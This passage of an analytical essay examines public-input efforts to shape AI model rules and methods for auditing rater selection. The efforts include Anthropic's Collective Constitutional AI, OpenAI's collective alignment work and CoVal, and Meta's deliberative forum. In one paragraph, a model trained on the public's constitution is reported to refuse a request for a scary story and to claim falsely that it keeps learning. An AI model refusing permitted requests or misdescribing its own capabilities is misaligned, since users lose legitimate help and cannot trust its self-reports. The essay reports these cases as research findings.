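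Participants could agree with a statement, disagree or pass. They had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement of their own, a rule meant to reduce duplicates and nonsense. It also meant that anyone who gave up after 20 votes could judge other people's ideas but never propose one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34 per person, which is actually the number of votes per statement submitted.)

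The researchers then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they considered irrelevant. One "irrelevant" statement was that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model could not do. An AI agent that can send email could do this, and people disagree about whether it should, so a moderator today would need a different reason to remove the statement.

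The researchers ranked the remaining statements by group-aware consensus, the Polis score described earlier, and took them from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose 95 to make the public's constitution comparable to Anthropic's own, which contained that many. They also merged similar statements, turning ten about objectivity and bias into four principles. The finished constitution doesn't record how many people raised each point or how much it mattered to them.

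The researchers had started the process with 21 seed statements of their own, because people in the pilots were often confused without examples. Seven came from Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference. But nine of the 21, including five of the seven from Anthropic's constitution, appear in the final constitution, either nearly unchanged or merged with similar statements. Of the eight seeds tagged as potentially controversial, only the one on conspiracy theories has a close counterpart there.

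Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the public's 75 principles beside the company's 58 and estimates that about half of the concepts overlap. The seed statements account for part of this overlap, although participants voted for the ones that survived and might have written the same things unprompted. The public's principles put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and they more often describe what the model should do than what it should avoid.

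The consensus score also removed the questions where a public decision would have mattered most. One seed statement put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither made it into the constitution because the two opinion groups disagreed about them. Nobody decided between them, and the constitution has no rule for conflicts between its principles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this left the trade-offs to the model.

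### How the public's model differed

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human feedback data and the number of training steps. The two models scored almost identically on tests of general knowledge (72.3 percent for the public's model and 72.4 for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability.

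Paid US raters found no clear difference in helpfulness between the models. On harmlessness, they slightly favoured the standard model, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53 percent of comparisons. The paper calls this difference only just statistically significant. Its table labels the row "harmfulness", which would reverse the meaning, but the text treats higher scores as better.

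On a test built from opinion surveys, the public's model matched the views of every US political group less closely than the standard model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to the model declining more often to give political opinions, probably because the public had asked for impartiality. A model that follows the public's rules may therefore match the public's views poorly, so a developer can't use one as a measure of the other.

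Other answers suggest that people didn't foresee how their principles would affect the model. One principle in the public's constitution favours the response that is "least scary", and when a user requested a very scary story about death, the public's model refused, while the standard model wrote one. Another principle favours signs of learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model said that it got smarter with more data and was continuously learning, while the standard model correctly replied that it didn't change as a result of conversations. The researchers picked these examples to show differences, so the examples don't show how common such answers were. But participants had voted on general statements without seeing any model behaviour, and someone who agrees that responses should not be scary may still want a ghost story when they request one.

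The bias results show that the constitution made a difference, but not that public authorship did, since a second group of Anthropic employees might also have written a document that lowered the bias scores. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* calls the participants representative and the outcome a success. Huang and colleagues are more careful, and try not to claim that their participants speak for the American public. They also chose, for privacy and ethical reasons, not to break down the votes by demographic group, so it is unclear whether the consensus held across those groups.

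The model was a research project. According to Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, the company chose one principle from the research, on disability rights, and added it to the constitution of its commercial models.

### What 80 percent agreement with OpenAI's rules means

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to compare it with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the US. Participants could explain their choices in their own language but had to be able to read English. That rule probably excludes few people in Kenya or the Netherlands but most people in Japan or Chile.

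Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected and ranked four possible answers to every prompt, without reading the Model Spec. One answer came from GPT-4o, and OpenAI generated the other three to cover a range of realistic opinions. This variety avoids much of the problem that Zhang and colleagues found, where raters could choose only among answers that all expressed similar values.

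OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the rules, not approval of the rules themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that the Model Spec can be interpreted in several ways. The model had also been trained on human preference data, so it might have predicted people's rankings fairly well without the rules. OpenAI could check this by having the model rank the answers again without the Model Spec. If agreement fell only to 77 percent, the Model Spec would account for just 3 of the 80 percentage points.

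OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether this brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the chatbot to pick up on an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this inference. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals expressed what they had meant.

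### The proposals that OpenAI refused

OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and risks the data couldn't show. The company was also less willing to change rules near the top of its hierarchy, which users and business customers can't override.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the study, gives an example of what passed. The Model Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new wording specified content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic, politician or party. This clarified an existing rule. Two proposals that would have allowed more did not pass:

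- Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale, individualised political targeting.
- A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but deferred the change, because it needed more research and product work to do this responsibly.

LLMBase gives much the same account of both decisions.

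There is a reasonable case for the first refusal, which concerns tailored political messages. A participant who ranks one persuasive message for one imaginary voter isn't prompted to consider what happens when a campaign orders ten million of them. OpenAI makes a similar point about erotica, which participants judged without weighing children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. But a lack of information is a reason to give participants the missing facts and ask them again. If they still wanted tailored political messages after hearing about mass targeting, OpenAI would have to defend its refusal as a disagreement with them.

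Public support seems to have had little influence on OpenAI's later decisions about erotica. In October 2025, weeks after deferring the proposal, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotic content for adults. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told critics that the company is "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). By March 2026 it was retreating from the plan. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) links the original announcement to reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT, and the retreat to a new focus on business customers and to technical problems, such as difficulty filtering out references to incest. These commercial and technical considerations seem to explain OpenAI's two changes of position in seven months better than anything the participants said.

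### CoVal and the reasons behind a ranking

In January 2026 OpenAI released more data from the participants. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes this dataset of the criteria they used to judge answers. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants rated six suggested criteria from -10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. Software removed entries that were unclear, irrelevant or too subjective to apply, which left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

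The full version keeps conflicting criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the response should avoid moral or religious commentary, and another is that it should include the Islamic context. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and it includes neither of these. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among the participants. A developer that trained on the core version would lose many of the minority positions that the full version preserves.

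The full version has a different problem, which comes from the formula for scoring an answer. Each criterion that an answer satisfies contributes:

`contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)`

The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but the weight grows slowly, so 16 raters count only twice as much as one. Participants didn't see the criteria that others had added, so each added criterion has only its author's rating. If the author rates it 10, it contributes 10, which is more than the 8 contributed by a criterion that 16 people mildly agree with, rating it 4 on average.

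The criteria still reflect preferences that people share. Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, 297 of them new to the study, rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. Both the newcomers and the people who had helped write the criteria preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 percent of the time. That rate is well short of certainty, but the answers were harder to choose between because they were all versions of the one that participants had originally liked best.

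CoVal gives participants no say over OpenAI's models, and OpenAI states that the criteria aren't its own. But outsiders can use CoVal to look for demands that the internal review left out, which they couldn't do with only a summary of the changes.

### Anthropic's survey and its invited guests

Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 people, far more than took part in either of these exercises. YouGov drew participants from its online panel in November and December 2025, with quotas in each state for age, gender, education and race. The national margin of error is 0.6 percentage points, which accounts for random sampling error but not the panel bias described earlier.

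The survey covered hopes, fears, AI at work and regulation. Curing diseases was the most common hope, and 71 percent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. None of the published results concerns how Claude should answer a particular request. Anthropic links the findings to its proposals for government policy and does not report changing any model because of them. Only 15 percent of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43 percent trusted independent experts to do so. People without that trust in AI companies are unlikely to be satisfied by a consultation whose results the company can set aside.

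In 2026, Anthropic instead held open-ended conversations with a few chosen people. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes meetings with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic wanted to learn how good character forms, without adopting any one tradition's worldview. Cosmos Institute counts more than a dozen such meetings.

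Scholars of neuroscience and character had discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. This led Anthropic to test a tool that Claude could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. With the tool built into its decision process, Claude showed markedly less misaligned behaviour on several internal tests. Anthropic hasn't yet worked out how much of the reduction came from the reminder and how much from pausing to call the tool. Testing a version that returned a blank message would help to separate the two effects. The company doesn't report putting the tool into a released model.

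The talks may have had other effects that outsiders can't trace. Anthropic also sought comments from people in different fields and traditions while writing its current constitution. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank external reviewers in *Claude's Constitution*, but the named authors are Anthropic staff and "several Claude models". The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes both nondisclosure agreements and demands to keep key parts of many conversations confidential. A guest whose advice Anthropic rejected may not be free to say so. Invited scholars can bring knowledge that a random sample lacks, but they have no mandate from other members of their traditions, and Anthropic chose whom to invite.

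### Letting people deliberate first

Huang and colleagues and OpenAI both say their projects lacked deliberation. Meta tried it in October 2023 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Their Community Forum brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing materials, discussed proposals in small online groups, put questions to experts, and answered the same survey before and after. Afterwards, majorities in each country accepted chatbots that draw on a user's past conversations, and chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know about it.

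A simple vote on "the AI should be friendly" can't produce a condition like that. Comparing the two surveys also shows whether learning about a subject changes people's minds. But deliberation takes hours, which excludes people who can't spare them. The organisers also choose the briefing materials and the experts. The forum was only advisory, so Meta could ignore it.

A smaller exercise can have more influence if its result takes effect directly. The specialists in Singapore's red-teaming challenge weren't a representative sample and didn't set rules for a model, but the kinds of bias they chose at their workshops determined what the challenge tested.

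### How to tell whether participants had power

The share of proposals that a company adopts is a poor measure of the public's influence. Suppose participants make 20 proposals, of which the company already planned to adopt 12, has no strong view on five and opposes three. If it adopts all but the three it opposes, it can report that it accepted 85 percent of the public's proposals, although participants changed only five decisions, or 25 percent. OpenAI, for example, already favoured allowing erotica in principle, so adopting the proposal to allow it would have been weak evidence that the public controlled the decision.

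A developer could measure the difference by having its staff write down their preferred rules before seeing the public's answers. That list would also reveal refusals that a summary might describe as practical delays.

A developer can let the public set some rules without handing over every decision. Some rules protect people outside the sample, and 1,000 Americans have no obvious right to vote away the safety of someone in another country. The developer could name a few questions in advance, promise to adopt the participants' answers, and publish a short list of grounds on which it may refuse. If that list included mass political targeting, participants would know before voting that they couldn't decide the rule on tailored political messages, and could spend their time on other questions.

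## Checking and reporting what an eligibility rule did

A developer can measure the effect of an eligibility rule by comparing the results it got with the results it would have got if it had admitted the people the rule excluded.

### The audit in order

1. Record how many people applied, how many the developer refused at each stage, and why. Ask refused applicants whether the developer may contact them again.
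2. Pay a random sample of the refused applicants to rate items that the pool has already rated, under the same instructions. Inviting only those who nearly passed would understate the difference.
3. Compare the two groups' ratings item by item. Then compare two random halves of the pool in the same way, to see how much difference arises by chance.
4. Restore the refused applicants in proportion to their share of all applicants, and count the verdicts that change.
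5. If the budget allows, train one reward model on the pool's ratings and another on the restored set, with the same number of comparisons in each.

The record should include people whose ratings the developer discards later. Munir and colleagues describe cleaning data after collection as a second stage at which people's views can disappear. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested methods of removing spammers, people who submit ratings without doing the task. Most spammers' ratings looked statistically like those of good raters, and the few spammers the methods could reliably identify tended to rate in a fixed pattern. With most methods, removing more people reduced the variety of opinions without catching spammers more accurately.

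Suppose 1,000 people apply and the developer admits 600, of whom 240, or 40 percent, object to an answer. The developer then asks 100 of the 400 refused applicants, and 70 object. Pooling the two groups gives 310 objectors out of 700, or 44 percent. But each of the 100 represents four refused applicants, so the correct figure is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 70 = 52 percent, which means a majority objects. The margin of error is 3 to 4 points, so the developer can't be sure that the rule changed the verdict on this answer. It needs to test many answers to see whether the rule regularly changes verdicts.

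A difference between the ratings of accepted and rejected applicants doesn't prove that the rule is wrong. If the rejected applicants failed a test on drug doses and now approve dangerous doses, the test correctly screened them out. If they answered the factual questions correctly and differ only on tone, the developer has probably selected for taste.

Finally, the developer should test both reward models on people whose ratings it didn't use in training. Suppose the first model predicts 72 percent of admitted raters' choices and 61 percent of refused applicants' choices, while the second predicts 71 and 68 percent. Including the refused applicants then lowers accuracy by one point for admitted raters and raises it by seven points for refused applicants.

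The audit misses people who never applied, including some the model is meant to serve. Munir and colleagues cite research on simplified text that found experts often overestimated how much people with intellectual disabilities would understand. A developer would have to recruit these readers separately.

### Restoring one rater's 14 reviews

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) reports a small re-admission test. The paper introduces a new method for scoring programs that rank search results. To check it, the researchers had 46 paid contractors grade documents in 311 pairs of result lists, with three people reviewing each pair. In 185 pairs, exactly one of the two scoring methods, new or standard, favoured the list the contractors preferred, and in 72.4 percent of those pairs it was the new method.

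A separate team handled recruitment and quality control. It could exclude a contractor only for reasons that involved neither scoring method, such as failed attention checks or low agreement with other contractors. It excluded one person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the result from 72.4 to 72.3 percent.

The change could not have been large, because the 14 reviews were about 1.5 percent of the total. Even if each had reversed the outcome for a different pair, the result would have fallen only to about 65 percent. The test is good evidence that this exclusion didn't matter, but the study also had a much broader eligibility rule. Every contractor needed at least a bachelor's degree in the documents' subject, and Schmidt and colleagues don't report how people without one would have graded the documents.

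Larger exclusions can affect results far more. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters from the PluriHarms data, the verdicts changed. They report inconsistency even among raters who passed attention checks, so auditing only those checks would not have predicted the change.

### What reweighting costs

If the pool contains too few members of a group, the developer can count their ratings more heavily. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that data on raters' backgrounds make this correction, called poststratification, possible. The weight for each member of a group is:

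`weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool`

The price is precision, because the result depends more on a few people. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted raters who would give an equally precise average:

`effective sample size = (sum of weights)^2 / (sum of squared weights)`

Suppose a group makes up 20 percent of the population but only 25 of 1,000 raters. Each member gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.025 = 8, and everyone else gets 0.8 / 0.975 = 0.82. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,256, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 2,256, or about 443. This means the 1,000 paid raters give about as much precision as 443 equally weighted raters would.

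| Group members among 1,000 raters | Weight of each | Effective sample size | Margin of error for a result near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 2 | 900 | 3.3 points |
| 25 | 8 | 443 | 4.7 points |
| 5 | 40 | 116 | 9.1 points |
| 0 | No weight works | Undefined | Undefined |

If the developer admitted nobody from a group, it has no ratings from that group to weight and can only calculate limits on the figure for the whole population. If the group makes up 20 percent of the population and 45 percent of the other raters object to an answer, the population figure could be anywhere from 36 percent, if nobody in the group objects, to 56 percent, if everyone in it does.

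Neither weighting nor a quota can correct for a rule that selects people by opinion within a group. Suppose 70 percent of the group object to an answer, but an agreement test admits mostly members who don't, so only 30 percent of the members in the pool object. If 20 percent of everyone else object, the true overall figure is 30 percent. Weighting the group's 25 members in the pool raises the pool's figure only from 20.3 to 22 percent. Measuring the rest of the gap would require ratings from the members the test refused.

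### What researchers and companies disclose

Published information is seldom enough for outsiders to repeat such checks, and the survey by Kunilovskaya and colleagues mentioned earlier shows what is missing. It covers papers from major language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2025 whose titles or abstracts contain terms such as "human evaluation". Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro filled in a form with 26 categories for each rating or labelling task. On a separate set of 72 tasks, its answers matched the researchers' agreed answers about as closely as two people's answers matched each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 compared with 0.59).

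Across all years, papers gave raters' expertise for 86.5 percent of tasks and the number of items for 86.0 percent, but raters' language proficiency for only 24.0 percent. Reporting of most other details improved from a low base:

| Detail reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of raters | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Whether raters were paid | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| Guidelines that others could reuse | 20.1% | 39.8% |
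| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Filtering after collection | 28.1% | 23.9% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The fall in reported filtering may not be real, because two people reading the same paper often disagreed about whether it described any filtering (alpha 0.19). A missing detail also doesn't mean the researchers skipped the step. But the keyword search favoured papers that discuss human raters prominently, so the true rates may be lower.

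Papers that used raters to evaluate models reported less than papers that created datasets. The checklist the conferences introduced in 2022 produced no clear increase in reporting. When raters disagreed, only 14 of the 2,667 tasks kept the spread of answers instead of settling on one.

Companies can disclose even less. In its reports on its early Gemini models, Google said it considers raters' gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" projects, but Chalkidis found no indication of whether these included preference data. The reports also omitted how much preference data there was and whether Google had filtered it. Zhang and colleagues give a much fuller account of Community Alignment. They explain that they asked raters for their own opinions instead of having them apply a rubric, and they publish how the work was distributed. The median rater completed 26 conversations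 and the busiest completed 249.

### Keeping identifiers without names

Many of these checks depend on knowing which ratings came from the same person. Suppose 100 items each have five ratings, and every item splits four to one. One person may have dissented 100 times, or 100 people may have dissented once each. The developer needs rater identifiers to tell these cases apart, to remove or restore one person's ratings, and to measure how much the busiest raters contributed. If it deletes the identifiers, nobody can do these things afterward.

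The preference dataset HelpSteer2 originally contained only average scores from five raters. A later update added the individual ratings, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. Individual ratings show how people split on an item, but linking one person's ratings across items requires an identifier. HelpSteer2 lacked rater identities, so Jha couldn't use it to repeat the comparison of experts and crowdworkers described earlier. PRISM was also unsuitable because each conversation had only one rater. A developer that wants to compare groups therefore needs both rater identifiers and overlapping items.

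A dataset can identify raters by the random numbers suggested earlier for verified raters instead of by name, as long as each rater keeps the same number throughout. Codes calculated from email addresses are less safe, because someone with a list of addresses could recalculate them. Giving raters new numbers in each public dataset makes it harder to follow them from one project to another.

Background details can still identify people. The pool may include only one pharmacist over 60 from a small country, so the public version of the data should use broad categories and leave out rare combinations. Outside auditors can run calculations on the full data inside the developer's systems and take away only the totals. For refused applicants, the developer can record the stage and reason for refusal without keeping the whole application, and delete the contact list after the audit.

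### How an AI judge carries the pool's majority forward

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, propose a test of whether an AI judge can replace a human rater. They draw three people's ratings of each item, measure agreement, replace one rating with the model's, and measure agreement again. They repeat this on many random resamples of the items. The model passes if, in at least 95 percent of resamples, agreement falls by less than this margin:

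`margin = 0.1 × (1 - agreement among people)`

If people's agreement is 0.40, replacing one of them can lower it by up to 0.06.

Omar and colleagues simulated ten raters in two groups, each with its own correct answer to every item, and varied the split from nine and one to five and five. A model that followed the larger group often passed, sometimes even with somewhat more errors than the people. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even with fewer errors than the people.

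A calculation shows why, using items on which the two groups give different answers and nobody makes a mistake. With nine raters in one group and one in the other, two randomly chosen raters agree 80 percent of the time. A model that follows the larger group agrees with a random rater 90 percent of the time, so it raises agreement. A model that follows the smaller group agrees only 10 percent of the time. With five raters in each group, two random raters agree 44 percent of the time, and a model that follows either group agrees with a random rater 50 percent of the time.

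An eligibility rule that cuts a group from five raters in ten to one in ten can cause an automated judge that agrees with that group to fail validation. The developer may then choose a judge that agrees with the other raters and use it on millions of answers that no person rates. The validation would look successful because it used the same skewed pool of raters.

Omar and colleagues recommend testing a judge against each group separately when it is meant to represent different perspectives. They did this with 13 demographic groups in the DICES data. Four models passed when tested against the whole pool of raters, but only one, Google's Gemma-3-12B, passed for every group. The other three failed for the 22 Latinx raters, and one of them also failed for two other groups.

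The failures were narrow, and testing 13 groups makes a model more likely to fail at least one by chance. In eight of the groups, agreement was also below 0.2, the minimum that Omar and colleagues recommend for the test. Agreement was highest among the Latinx raters, at 0.25, so low agreement doesn't explain the failures in that group.

### What to ask before accepting the claim

A developer that says its model reflects human preferences should be able to provide these facts:

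- The population whose preferences it means, and the number of people who applied, were refused and had their ratings discarded, with reasons.
- Who decided on exclusions, and whether they could see how each one affected the result.
- The number of raters whose ratings it used, and the share that came from the busiest 1 percent.
- The instructions, including whether raters gave their own opinions or applied company policy.
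- How a random sample of refused applicants rated the same items, and how many verdicts changed when the developer restored them. A stable ranking of models isn't a substitute, since reversals can cancel out.
- How it combined conflicting ratings, and how often raters disagreed.
- The largest weight, the effective sample size, and any group with no members in the pool.
- For an AI judge, the pool it was tested against, its results in each group, and its exact prompt and output format. When Jha changed only the output format, one judge gave the same verdict on just 47 percent of 500 items.
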